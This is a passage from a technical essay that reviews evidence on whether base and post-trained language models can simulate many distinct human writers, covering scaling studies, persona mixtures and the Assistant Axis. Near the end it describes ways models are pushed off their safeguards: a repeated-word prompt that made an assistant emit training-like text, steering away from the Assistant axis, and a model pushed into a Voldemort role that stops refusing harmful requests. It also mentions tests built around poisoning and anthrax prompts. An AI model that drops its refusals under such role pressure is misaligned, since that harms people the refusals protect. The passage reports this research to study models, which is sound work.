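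That calculation uses the writer's own text as the context for each prediction. When a model generates text, the context increasingly consists of its own output, so one error can lead to more. If each token has a one in a thousand chance of being out of character, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no errors, and a text of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance.

A slip also affects what comes next, because the model treats it as evidence about the writer. If a Victorian diarist writes "okay", the text starts to look like a modern novelist's imitation of a diary, and further anachronisms become more likely. A base model gets little practice at recovering from its own slips, because it is trained on existing text rather than its own output.

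Two experiments show how such a feedback loop could work, although the researchers planted the errors in both. Karvonen's chess networks played worse after random moves, and Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples. A model's own mistakes could have the same effect.

Scale may both help and hurt faithfulness. A stronger model should make fewer slips, but bugs in the prompt hurt larger versions of Codex more, perhaps because they were better at inferring from the bugs what kind of programmer was writing. An ideal predictor would not have this problem, since everything it wrote would fit some author in its mixture. For actual models, scale makes long texts more faithful only if slips become rarer faster than the model's reaction to each slip grows.

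## What the argument predicts about scale, and what base models show

Premise 5 is about what changes as models get stronger, so testing it takes base models of several scales. Scale here mostly means compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. Developers can spend it on a larger network, on more text, or on both. If stronger predictors represent more writers in more detail, then a base model with more compute behind it should:

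1. tell rarer writers apart,
2. predict each writer's text better, though with diminishing gains,
3. need less text to recognise a writer, and
4. play weak characters as weakly as it plays strong ones strongly.

### Where the predictions come from

Learning a rare style lowers a model's average loss very little, so a small model prompted to simulate a minor Victorian clergyman should produce a generic one. The argument predicts that only a much larger model would produce two such clergymen whom a reader could tell apart.

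Gains in predicting any one writer should diminish, because loss tends to fall by a roughly constant proportion each time compute grows tenfold. Suppose a model's avoidable loss on a writer's text is 0.5 bits per token, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of what remains. Three increases lower the loss to 0.4, 0.32 and then 0.256. The third takes a hundred times as much extra compute as the first and lowers the loss by about two-thirds as much.

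A better portrait of a writer also makes the writer easier to recognise. Let $p$ be the writer's true distribution over tokens, $q_w$ the model's portrait of the writer and $q_g$ its portrait of a typical person. Each token the writer produces then supplies an average of

$$D(p \,\|\, q_g) - D(p \,\|\, q_w)$$

bits of evidence for the right portrait over the generic one, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The rare writer in the earlier calculation, whom a model with a perfect portrait recognises in about 40 tokens, takes 50 tokens if the portrait is off by 0.1 bits and 100 if it is off by 0.3. If the portrait is off by 0.5 bits or more, the model never recognises the writer, however long the text is.

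The prediction about weak characters follows from janus's claim that a model's power limits how competent its characters can be, but not how incompetent. A larger model should be able to lose at chess by making the blunders a beginner would make. When Karvonen steered the two chess networks, the larger one had a wider range of win rates, but its weakest play was stronger than the smaller network's. Win rates also don't show whether either network lost the way weak players do.

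When the prompt gives no hint, which character appears depends on each writer's share of the training text. More compute gives the model a better estimate of that share, but the share itself depends on who assembled the corpus. Suppose two developers train on the same diaries and advertisements, the first in a ratio of nine to one and the second in a ratio of one to nine. Both models could simulate both kinds of writer very well, yet an empty prompt would usually produce a diary from the first model and an advertisement from the second. A finding that larger models are ruder or more truthful by default is therefore not evidence for or against premise 5.

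### Lower loss without better characters

The argument goes from lower loss to better characters, and this step has a gap. Average loss covers every kind of text in the test set:

$$L = \sum_d w_d L_d,$$

where $w_d$ is the share of tokens that come from domain $d$ and $L_d$ is the loss there. If code makes up 20% of the tokens and a model gets 0.25 bits per token better at code, the average falls by 0.05 bits. That is a hundred times as much as the model would gain from learning a thousand rare styles, each found in one token per million. Yet getting better at code need not add a single character.

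Factual knowledge is a less clear-cut case. A model that learns the boiling point of ethanol will simulate chemists more faithfully. But all its chemists improve in the same way, so they don't become easier to tell apart.

How much skill at one kind of text carries over to another is an empirical question. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues ask how far a model's ability to write code transfers to writing English. They propose a method for translating a scaling law from one dataset to another, even when one dataset is all code and the other contains none.

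The rate at which loss falls doesn't reveal the cause either. For models limited by the amount of training data, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* predicts this rate from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token shrinks as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable parameters and no term for authors, and it closely matches the results of training GPT-2- and LLaMA-style models on two datasets.

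Knowing the author might still matter a good deal, since uncertainty shrinks with more context partly because the context reveals who is writing. But this statistic combines information about the writer with information about topic, grammar and plot. A scaling curve alone can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

### Filtered and machine-written training text

Most developers filter web text for quality and harmful content before training on it, and a filter can remove some groups' writing more than others'. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they describe. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented in the remaining text.

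*Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that open training corpora often under-represent and misrepresent African American Language, a variety of English. The paper also cites earlier evidence that the word blocklist used to build the web corpus C4 disproportionately removed text in this variety.

Suppose a filter discards a third of one group's documents and leaves everyone else's alone. The group's starting weight falls to about two-thirds of its old value. A model can make up for that with 0.6 bits of evidence, which a distinctive style supplies in a token or two. The effect on learning is more serious, because the model has fewer examples of the group's less common habits and so learns them later or not at all. A larger network can't recover what the missing documents contained.

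Misrepresentation is different because scale may make it worse. If much of the text in a dialect comes from outsiders imitating it, a stronger predictor will reproduce the imitation more exactly, as with novelists' portrayals of farmers.

Filtering can also widen the range of voices. If a filter removes duplicated advertisements and automatically generated pages, a larger share of the remaining text comes from distinct people.

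Training on machine-written text tends to narrow the range of what a model writes. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) describes it as a robust finding that such training can distort a model's output distribution, partly by reducing linguistic diversity. Its experiments, which include models as large as Llama-3.1-70B, show that the damage can be smaller when the text comes from several source models instead of one. Because these experiments fine-tuned existing models, they indicate the likely direction of the effect in a base model trained on some machine-written pages, but not its size.

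Such text can also make loss misleading. Suppose a model's loss is 3 bits per token on human prose and 2 on the output of an older chatbot. If chatbot output replaces half the human prose in a test set, the average loss falls from 3 to 2.5 bits although the model hasn't changed. Losses are therefore hard to compare between models unless the models share a training corpus and a test set.

### Simulating surveys, experiments and life histories

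In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) evaluated 85 base models, all with the Qwen3 architecture and all trained on the same web corpus, DCLM. The models had 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, and training each one took between $10^{18}$ and $10^{20}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). They belong to a suite of 255 models that *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) introduced.

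These models are small by current standards. The 34-billion-parameter Yi 1.5 trained on 3.6 trillion tokens, which took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is about seven thousand times as much as the largest of the 85 models took.

Ziems and colleagues tested the models on three tasks. The first used the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's opinions and values. The researchers grouped respondents by country or region (17 in all), sex, age, education, social class, religiosity, and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. A prompt described a group through a series of answered questions. One such group was rural, working-class, millennial Bangladeshi women who had a primary education and considered religion very important. The model then gave a probability to each possible answer to a new question,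 such as how important family is. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the group's real answers and the model's probabilities.

The second task used Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from psychological experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between four keys that give different numbers of points. The model predicts the participant's next choice from their choices and rewards so far.

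The third used Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has surveyed Americans in six waves since 1986. Given a respondent's earlier answers, the model had to predict an answer from the 2019 wave, such as how often the person talks on the telephone with friends, neighbours or relatives.

For each compute budget, the researchers found the best division between network size and amount of text. They then fitted a straight line through the best points,

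$$\log L = \beta \log C + \alpha,$$

where $L$ is the loss on the task, $C$ is compute, and $\beta$ is negative if the loss falls as compute grows.

| Task | What the model predicts | Fit to the line ($r^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | How a group's answers divide between the options | 0.85 |
| Psych-101 | A participant's next choice | 0.97 |
| Americans' Changing Lives | A respondent's answer in 2019 | 0.88 |

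The $r^2$ is the share of the variation in loss that the line accounts for. The lines are fitted only to the best point for each budget, so they use far fewer than 85 points. A high $r^2$ shows that the improvement was regular but doesn't measure how large it was.

Even so, this is good evidence that larger base models predict people better, with diminishing gains. The models were trained only to continue web pages, yet their predictions of survey answers and experimental choices improved steadily. On these axes, a straight line means each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, so the absolute gains shrink. Ziems and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison of 45 models, SimBench, which found diminishing returns among the larger ones.

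### Larger models and under-represented populations

To find out what happens beyond $10^{20}$ FLOP, Ziems and colleagues evaluated 35 openly available base models with up to 70 billion parameters, from families that included Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo. The models' training data differed, and some of it was machine-written, so the researchers compared the models by general ability instead of compute. They combined scores on a range of benchmarks into a single number that accounted for 62% of the variation between the models.

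General ability explained 60% of the variation in how well the models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. To estimate roughly how much each place features in training text, the researchers counted mentions of ten of its largest cities in a billion tokens of DCLM. Places with more mentions tended to show a closer link between general ability and fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.8). These counts include text by outsiders, though, and foreign journalists may have written much of what a corpus contains about Yangon.

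Ziems and colleagues conclude that simulations of under-represented populations will improve more slowly. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* provides a way to describe such differences. If loss falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for one group and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for another, then the ratio of the second group's loss to the first's is

$$\frac{b}{a}\,C^{\alpha-\beta}.$$

The fraction $b/a$ is the initial disparity, and the exponent determines whether it changes with scale. If both groups improve at the same rate, the ratio is the same at every scale. If the exponents are 0.10 and 0.08, a hundredfold increase in compute raises the ratio by about 10%, even though both groups' losses fall.

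The results for Myanmar complicate this conclusion. Among the 85 controlled models, loss for Myanmar fell steadily with compute ($r^2 = 0.9$). Perhaps those models made better use of the same corpus as compute increased, whereas the developers of the 35 larger models raised benchmark scores partly by choosing text unrelated to Myanmar. If so, the weak link between the results for Myanmar and general ability would reflect the choice of data as well as a limit of scale.

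Models that are better at code are evidently not always much better at predicting people, which also bears on the gap between lower loss and better characters. For Canada, fidelity correlated most strongly with tests of everyday common sense ($r = -0.78$ and $-0.73$, negative because a lower loss is better) and less strongly with multi-step reasoning ($-0.42$) and programming ($-0.38$). On Americans' Changing Lives, the correlations with reasoning and programming were close to zero ($-0.04$ and $-0.10$).

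### How far the trends might go

Ziems and colleagues used their fits to estimate how much more compute it would take to improve the simulations. In one Psych-101 experiment, the best of the 35 models predicted 72% of choices correctly, and they estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much compute. On Americans' Changing Lives, the best model was right 65% of the time, and gaining another five percentage points would take over a thousand times as much compute.

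For Myanmar, the best model's divergence from the real answers was 0.48, and the paper estimates that it could approach zero with 83 times as much compute. This estimate assumes that the divergence falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute, which would soon make it negative, and a divergence can't be negative. Under the power law that the paper states, a slope of $-0.25$ would only reduce the divergence to about 0.16 with the same increase in compute. The survey's sample sizes also limit how low the measured divergence can go. Some groups may have as few as 30 respondents, and for a question with four options, chance variation among 30 people would give even a perfect model a divergence of about 0.05.

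The estimate for Americans' Changing Lives has the opposite problem and is too low. Ziems and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy at 77%, the value at zero loss on their line relating accuracy to loss. But a model with zero loss would be certain of every correct answer and have 100% accuracy, so the line must bend before that point. Ziems and colleagues advise readers to treat the extrapolations as rough magnitudes.

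### Where scale did not help

They expect no improvement from scale alone on at least a third of the Psych-101 tasks. On one of these, loss did not fall with compute. On seven others, lower loss was only weakly related to higher accuracy. The results on those seven count less against premise 5 than they seem to, because accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity to someone whose choices vary. If a participant presses two keys at random, each equally often, a perfect simulation predicts the next press only half the time.

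The clearer exceptions are the six tasks on which the fall in loss was too small to distinguish from no change. One is about risk aversion, people's tendency to prefer a safe option to a gamble. Another, the one with no fall at all, has options whose payoffs are correlated, so that people can use what they learn about one to guess the value of others. (Among the 35 larger models, loss on this task did fall as general ability rose, with an $r^2$ of 0.36, so the flat trend may not hold at every scale.)

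The models may have had the relevant ability but needed more than a prompt to show it. To check, Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 base models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 16 million tokens of Psych-101. They then compared model sizes on five tasks where scale had helped little and two where it had clearly helped.

Larger models did significantly better on both of the tasks where scale had already helped, so the experiment could detect an effect of size. Of the other five tasks, they did better on only one, which concerned how people who value future rewards differently explore their options. Ziems and colleagues infer that the original problem there was a mismatch between these participants and the training text. Size made no significant difference on the remaining four, which included the tasks on risk, correlated payoffs and catastrophic forgetting. Catastrophic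 forgetting, in which learning a new task erases an old one, affects people and language models differently.

These results count somewhat against the prediction about weak characters. People who avoid good gambles or generalise wrongly fall short of an ideal player, and a faithful simulation has to fall short in the same way. On another task, comparing people with and without amnesia, a model's general ability barely predicted its performance. But a flat trend can also mean that little remains to learn. People's attitudes to risk can change from one session to the next, and no model could predict such changes from a transcript. A better test would compare each model's errors with those of weak and strong performers on the same task.

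The survey results are a poor measure of range. A model could predict the national average for every group of Canadians and still have a fairly low divergence, just as one model in the village example gave everyone the same answers and was right 70% of the time. Measuring range with this survey would require checking whether the predictions for two groups differ as much as the groups do, and in the same direction.

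They also do not test recognition, although a researcher could do so with Psych-101. Its prompts contain a participant's own record, so one could compare the loss after five choices with the loss after fifty at each model size. If larger models recognise people sooner, their advantage should appear early in the record.

### Telling writers apart from one sample

The authorship experiments of Miralles-González and colleagues come closer to testing recognition. They had a chat model rewrite each text in a neutral style. A base model was then given the original and neutral versions of one text by a candidate author, followed by the neutral version of the disputed text, and it assigned probabilities to the tokens of the disputed original. The method attributed the disputed text to the candidate whose sample made the original most probable. The table shows how often this was correct on four datasets.

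| Base model | Company emails | Fiction (2012 set) | Fan fiction (2018 set) | Fan fiction (2019 set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 1 billion parameters | 23.7% | 33.3% | 46.4% | 70.0% |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 23.7% | 60.7% | 63.3% | 84.5% |
| Llama, 1 billion | 22.6% | 44.1% | 52.2% | 72.4% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 21.5% | 71.4% | 70.5% | 89.0% |

On fiction, larger models told authors apart much better when given the same samples, which suggests that they would need less text to reach a given accuracy. On emails, size made no difference. Miralles-González and colleagues think this is because the email data are noisy, with erroneous messages and candidate sets of irregular size.

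Some of the improvement probably comes from topic. In a related test, the model had to decide whether two texts had the same author. On fan fiction from 2020, the F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) rose from 73% with a 1-billion-parameter model to 85% with a 24-billion-parameter one. On two sets of Reddit posts selected so that topic would give little help, it rose from 62% to 68% and from 63% to 69%. The gain from scale was about half as large when the models had to rely mainly on style.

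Larger models are also better at learning from examples in general, and they may remember more fan fiction from training, so these experiments support the prediction about recognition without showing why larger models do better. The experiments also test only whether a model can tell writers apart, and a model that can do this may still fail to write two texts that a reader could distinguish.

### The missing measurement of range

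No one appears to have directly measured how many characters base models of different sizes can produce. The nearest evidence comes from *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, which had base models write the next turn in real conversations, eight times for each conversation. The paper reports each model's perplexity on what the person actually wrote, which is another way to express loss (a perplexity of 8 corresponds to 3 bits per token). It also estimates how many effectively different meanings the eight continuations had, from 1 to 8.

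| Conversations | Perplexity, Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity, Qwen2.5-14B | Different continuations, 7B | Different continuations, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit threads | 14.67 | 12.89 | 6.47 | 6.40 |
| Chatbot users (WildChat) | 4.09 | 3.80 | 5.97 | 6.07 |
| Chatbot users (LMSYS) | 3.63 | 3.46 | 6.22 | 6.19 |
| Booking dialogues (MultiWOZ) | 5.27 | 5.12 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Travel planning (DialOp) | 12.92 | 12.32 | 6.32 | 6.27 |

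The larger model predicted people better in all five cases, but its continuations were no more varied. It could still be able to simulate a wider range of people, because the measure only counts different things to say at one point in one conversation. The earlier turns already reveal something about the speaker, so a model that recognises the speaker sooner should produce fewer kinds of continuation there. A weak model can also score highly by going off topic.

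The same experiments also checked whether sampled text resembles human text. An ideal predictor would, on average, predict its own samples exactly as well as it predicts human text. On Reddit, both models predicted their own samples less well than the human comments, by 0.28 bits per token for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. The larger model's writing was therefore no closer to the ideal by this measure, although its predictions were better. On another measure, which compares whole collections of human and generated comments and gives 1 for a perfect match, the larger model did slightly better (0.967 against 0.956).

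Studies of chat models have measured variety more directly. Xiao and colleagues did so with simulated people, and *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classified the protagonists of 4,400 machine-written stories by eight pairs of opposites, such as simple or complex and changing or static. Model size did not appear to affect which types of protagonist the stories contained. But eight pairs allow only 256 types. The prompts also specified a genre but not what the protagonist should be like, so the study measures the characters that models write by default.

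Variety of wording is an even weaker guide. *Measuring Lexical Diversity of Synthetic Data Generated through Fine-Grained Persona Prompting* (2025) found that larger models used a more varied vocabulary, but that detailed persona descriptions did not make the text meaningfully more varied than brief ones did.

A direct test could use base models of several sizes trained on the same corpus. A researcher would prompt each model with samples from writers whose share of that corpus is known, and a judge would try to match the generated texts to the writers. If the judge's matches carry $I$ bits about which writer was in the prompt, the model has in effect produced $2^I$ distinguishable characters. With 1,024 equally likely writers, perfect matching gives 10 bits, while 5 bits would correspond to 32 characters. The judge should also try to match the writers' own unseen texts, because a low score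 on those would mean the judge, not the model, was the limit.

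## What post-training does to the range of characters

Premise 6 is that a chat model can still play every character its base model could. Post-training certainly changes the default, since anyone who opens a chat window gets the Assistant. It is less clear whether the other characters are gone or just harder to reach with an ordinary prompt. Samples of text show how much the output has narrowed. Researchers have looked inside the networks to find out whether they can still write the other characters.

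### Why reward favours one voice

Base-model training rewards a model for matching the distribution of human text. Suppose 70% of people would answer a message with a joke and 30% with a plain reply. The average loss is lowest, at 0.88 bits, for a model that gives the joke a probability of 70%. A model that gives the joke 1% and the plain reply 99% has an average loss of 4.7 bits.

Reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to match the human proportions of plain replies and jokes. If raters score the plain reply at 1 and the joke at 0.9, a model that keeps to those proportions averages 0.93, and one that never jokes averages 1. Even this slight preference for the plain reply makes dropping the joke altogether the best strategy.

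Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning, $r$ is the score for reply $y$ to message $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the plain reply's probability rises from 30% to 54%. With $\beta = 0.02$, it rises to 98%.

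The formula has the same form as the version of Bayes's rule in *The persona selection model*, with the exponential in place of the likelihood. Here too, a character's weight can shrink without reaching zero, which is the best theoretical case for premise 6. But the formula describes an ideal optimum, and training changes parameters that the network uses for all its text, so the network could lose skills that no rater checks.

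Post-training also includes training the model to predict example dialogues, as in pretraining, but the replies in these dialogues are mostly in a single voice. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, by Minwoo Kang and colleagues, describes consistency as a goal of post-training as a whole, since developers want much the same reply to the same prompt. If the model is viewed as a mixture of authors, the weights on different personalities would then hardly depend on the preceding text.

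### The same conversations before and after post-training

Kang and colleagues ran the next-turn test described earlier on base models and their post-trained versions, using the same five collections of dialogue. The paper lists seven matched pairs, but its tables include only six. The base models simply continued the transcript, while the post-trained models were told to continue it as the user.

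A model that matched people perfectly would again have equal perplexity on human text and on its own text. Perplexity on its own text also measures the entropy of the model's predictions, or how widely they spread over possible replies. The table gives the results for Reddit, with the base model's figure before each arrow and the post-trained model's after it.

| Model | Perplexity on human comments | Perplexity on its own comments | Different continuations, out of 8 | MAUVE |
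|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 → 23.2 | 19.3 → 6.9 | 6.4 → 4.8 | 0.97 → 0.69 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 10.7 → 13.4 | 17.2 → 10.4 | 6.2 → 5.1 | 0.97 → 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 → 36.8 | 17.9 → 2.9 | 6.5 → 4.4 | 0.96 → 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 12.9 → 32.2 | 16.5 → 2.8 | 6.4 → 4.1 | 0.97 → 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 129.9 | 23.3 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 3.5 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.3 → 86.0 | 21.2 → 3.3 | 6.3 → 3.3 | 0.96 → 0.78 |

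MAUVE, the earlier measure, is 1 when collections of human and generated text match perfectly. It falls if the model writes kinds of text that people don't, or leaves out kinds that they do.

Post-training raised Qwen3-14B's loss on human comments from 3.7 to 6.4 bits per token, while its loss on its own comments fell from 4.4 to 1.7 bits. Its predictions of what a Reddit user would say next had become very confident, but they were usually wrong.

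The pattern holds beyond Reddit. In all thirty comparisons, covering six model pairs and five collections, the post-trained model predicted people's text less well than its base, and its eight continuations had fewer distinct meanings. Its MAUVE score was lower in 28. The two exceptions were the Qwen2.5 chat models on booking dialogues, which scored slightly higher than their bases (0.75 against 0.71 for the larger one). They also more closely matched the order in which people made requests, gave information and said thanks.

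How much range a model loses depends heavily on how its developer post-trains it. Post-training worsened Mistral's predictions by only 0.3 bits per token on Reddit and less than 0.1 on booking dialogues, but it worsened Qwen3-8B's by 3.2 bits on Reddit. Part of the Qwen3 figure may come from the measurement, because these models usually write out their reasoning before a reply and may assign a low probability to an immediate comment. A large loss of range is therefore common but doesn't seem inevitable.

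Post-training does not reduce every measure of variety. On one set of chatbot conversations, Mistral's chat version repeated fewer phrases across its eight continuations than the base model did, but its continuations had fewer distinct meanings.

In one example of this narrowing, a person planning a trip has a private list of ten wishes, and the other speaker has just asked how they are doing. The real person and the base model both answer that they are fine. The chat model says it is fine and immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. An automatic annotator found 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per turn for chat models, compared with 0.9 for humans and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Kang and colleagues point out that the count exaggerates the difference, because chat models tend to repeat the wording of their instructions, which makes their wishes easier to spot.

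### Limits of the comparison

The results are strong evidence about what chat models write when given a simple instruction, but weaker evidence against premise 6, which concerns the best that any prompt can achieve. Kang and colleagues did not search for the prompt that produces the most human-like writing. The two kinds of model also had different prompts, so some of the gap in the table may come from the prompts instead of the weights.

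The base models also fall short of the ideal. On one set of chatbot conversations, Mistral's base model had a surprisal 1.3 bits per token higher on its own text than on human text, although Kang and colleagues describe the base models as being at "near-parity" between the two. On Reddit, its gap was 0.7 bits and the chat version's was 0.4 bits in the other direction, so the chat version would count as the better match by this test alone. The base model is the better match on MAUVE, and this disagreement is a good reason to use several measures.

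Kang and colleagues concede other weaknesses in base models:

- They sometimes go off topic or write nonsense. After someone had asked a chatbot whether it was ChatGPT 4, one base model's next message for that person was "How can we make you the me?"
- They can lose track of a person's intentions in a long conversation.
- They struggle to leave out knowledge that a character shouldn't have. They do reproduce many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people make them.
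- On personality questionnaires, the traits of simulated people correlate more strongly with each other than those of real people do.

Base models have the same trouble with knowledge as chat models, so post-training can't be its only cause. This trouble is also relevant to the earlier prediction that stronger predictors should play weak characters well.

A judge who looks at single replies will probably miss the loss of variety. Kang and colleagues discuss a study in which judges compared a person with a GPT model and mistook the model for the human about 70% of the time. They argue that the judges could tell the two apart quite well but attached the wrong label. A model that gave the most human-sounding reply every time would win such a test even though it had no variety.

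### A base model proposes and a chat model selects

The paper's remedy for rambling base models is to pair one with a chat model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and the chat model chooses one but may not edit it. The chat model can reject replies that make no sense, but it can't rewrite them in its own voice.

Kang and colleagues say that tandems achieve the best overall accuracy and diversity, but their tables show less favourable results. On booking dialogues, using Mistral's base model as the writer and Qwen3-14B as the selector raised the MAUVE score from the base model's 0.67 to 0.87. With Qwen3-14B's base model as the writer, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.40. On Reddit, both tandems scored slightly below their base models. Each tandem's continuations were less varied than its base model's on every collection, though far more varied than those of the Qwen3-14B chat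 model.

When the chat model also wrote the candidates, the replies were less varied. Its eight replies on Reddit had about 3.1 different meanings among them, and its MAUVE score on booking dialogues was 0.10. The tandem therefore gets its variety from the base model, and its success doesn't show that the chat model can still write in the voices of many different people. At most, it suggests that a chat model can still recognise a plausible human reply that it would rarely write.

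### Features that carry over

Most of a network's internal features seem to represent similar things before and after post-training. Sparse autoencoders find such features, and Marks and colleagues cite several studies in which one trained on a base model also worked well on the chat version. If post-training had destroyed the other characters, one might expect it to have changed many of these features.

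The transfer is not perfect. According to Marks and colleagues, a 2025 study by Minder and colleagues found that less than 1% of features existed only in the post-trained model. These features often involve refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that separate turns in a chat.

Even a small percentage of new features could matter a great deal. A single new feature for refusal could affect thousands of conversations, while many old features might rarely be active. Marks and colleagues add that features which survive from the base model may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers' methods would overstate how much survives.

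A chat model seems to use the same machinery for different characters. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a network's activations that tracks how much the current character likes a task. When the model played its usual Assistant, this direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model played an evil persona, it was strongly active for phishing.

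### Text outside the chat format

A more direct check is to give a chat model ordinary text without the markers of a conversation. In the experience of Marks and colleagues, chat models then write much as base models do. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", the model treated it as text inside a programming notebook and produced the rest of the file instead of a poem.

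Researchers found in 2023 that an assistant asked in a chat to repeat a word such as "company" many times may eventually drift into text that resembles its training documents. This fits premise 6, since the Assistant disappears and the model seems to act as a general predictor of documents. But Marks and colleagues give examples and don't measure loss or variety. A continuation can look like an ordinary document even if it comes from a narrower range of authors than the base model would draw on.

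Their coin-flip test shows that such differences exist. They wrote a user message that assigns a task based on a coin flip. If the coin lands heads, the task is to calculate the chance of rolling a total of seven with two dice, and if it lands tails, the task is to write a program that calculates how to poison a city's water supply most effectively. The message breaks off as the user reports how the coin landed, and the model has to supply the next word.

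Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. The user is speaking, so the Assistant's preferences should not affect the coin. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 combinations of preferred and disliked tasks, swapping which one went with heads, and the effect persisted. The base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically gave heads and tails nearly equal probabilities.

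In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the start of a document with instructions for making anthrax, again without any chat format. It changed the subject every time.

Marks and colleagues consider several explanations. The network might have acquired preferences of its own that match the Assistant's. It might have learned to tell stories that go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits might have leaked into everything the network writes, including other characters' words.

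Leakage would be a serious problem for fidelity. In the coin-flip test, the user is a different character from the Assistant and the coin isn't a character, yet training on the Assistant's replies changed the model's predictions for both. If the coin were fair, these predictions would have an average loss of 3.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for predicting 50/50. A chat model might also write a novel's villain as slightly too helpful, or make the villain's plans fail too often. However, these tests used extreme material, so they don't show how much leakage affects ordinary text, such as a letter about gardening.

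### The Assistant Axis

Christina Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis*, mapped where the Assistant lies among other characters. They used the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and a list of 275 roles that another model helped write, from gamer and consultant to oracle and hive. Each model answered 240 questions under five prompts for each role. A judge model discarded answers that didn't express the role. The researchers averaged each model's activations over the remaining answers to get a point for each role.

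They used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which these points differ. The method finds the direction along which the points vary most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. In all three models, the first direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to ones such as reviewers and consultants. The order of the roles along it was very similar across the models, with correlations above 0.92.

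The default Assistant is almost at the end of this line, within 0.03 of it on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. On the next nine directions, it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average over the roles, which gives nearly the same line.

They then steered the models along it. Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on the character in its prompt. When told to be a lawyer, an unsteered model typically said it was a language model that could help with legal questions, while a steered one was more likely to claim to be the lawyer. Stronger steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style whatever the prompt. Some conversations had a similar effect without any steering, especially those with emotionally vulnerable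 users or those that asked the model to reflect on its own workings. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

The axis also appears in Gemma's base model, the only public base version among the three. When the researchers ran the chat model's role-play answers through it, the main directions were nearly identical to the chat model's. The base model therefore already distinguished such texts in the same way, but it was only reading them. The comparison wouldn't show whether a base model would write a hundred different bards where the chat model writes one.

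Steering base models towards the Assistant end of the direction made them favour helpful human types, such as consultants and coaches, and write fewer spiritual figures. The direction therefore seems to have corresponded to certain kinds of people before post-training, and post-training placed the Assistant among them.

A chat model also has to keep track of the user, who is another character in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin tracked Qwen 3 32B's position on the axis during a conversation that gradually leads the model to say it is conscious. When they held the model's replies near the Assistant end, its activations while reading the user's messages hardly changed. They suggest that the axis describes the user instead during those messages. They call the result preliminary, and it comes from a single conversation, but it is weak evidence that the network still represents speakers other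 than the Assistant.

### How few dimensions separate characters

Lu and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the variation between roles. Although each network's activations have thousands of dimensions, 4 directions explain 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. This supports the view that models build characters by combining traits, since there would be no particular reason for separately stored characters to vary along only a few directions.

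A few dimensions can still describe many characters, because positions along each one can be combined. Ten distinguishable positions along each of Gemma's four directions would give 10,000 combinations. The remaining 30% of the variance may also contain much of what makes an individual recognisable.

The method suits broad types better than individuals, because each point averages hundreds of answers and the list of roles contains archetypes. Four directions may be enough to separate a pirate from an accountant, but two Victorian clergymen would probably end up at nearly the same point. Beckmann and Butlin also caution that the finding rests on one study of 275 roles in fairly small open models.

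The number of directions rises with model size, from Gemma's 27 billion parameters to Llama's 70 billion, as expected from premise 5. But the three models come from three developers, and any other difference between them could explain the pattern.

Characters may also differ in how much of a model's behavior they affect. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas, stable profiles that affect most of what a model does, from roles, which a model adopts on top of a persona. They cite work in which a chat model convincingly played historical figures while its internal representation of what is true stayed mostly the same. In another of their examples, the Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model pushed further into the character does not. If they are right, a chat model that plays Darwin is often an Assistant playing Darwin, whereas a base model plays Darwin directly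 unless its text suggests an Assistant.

### Villains that survive post-training

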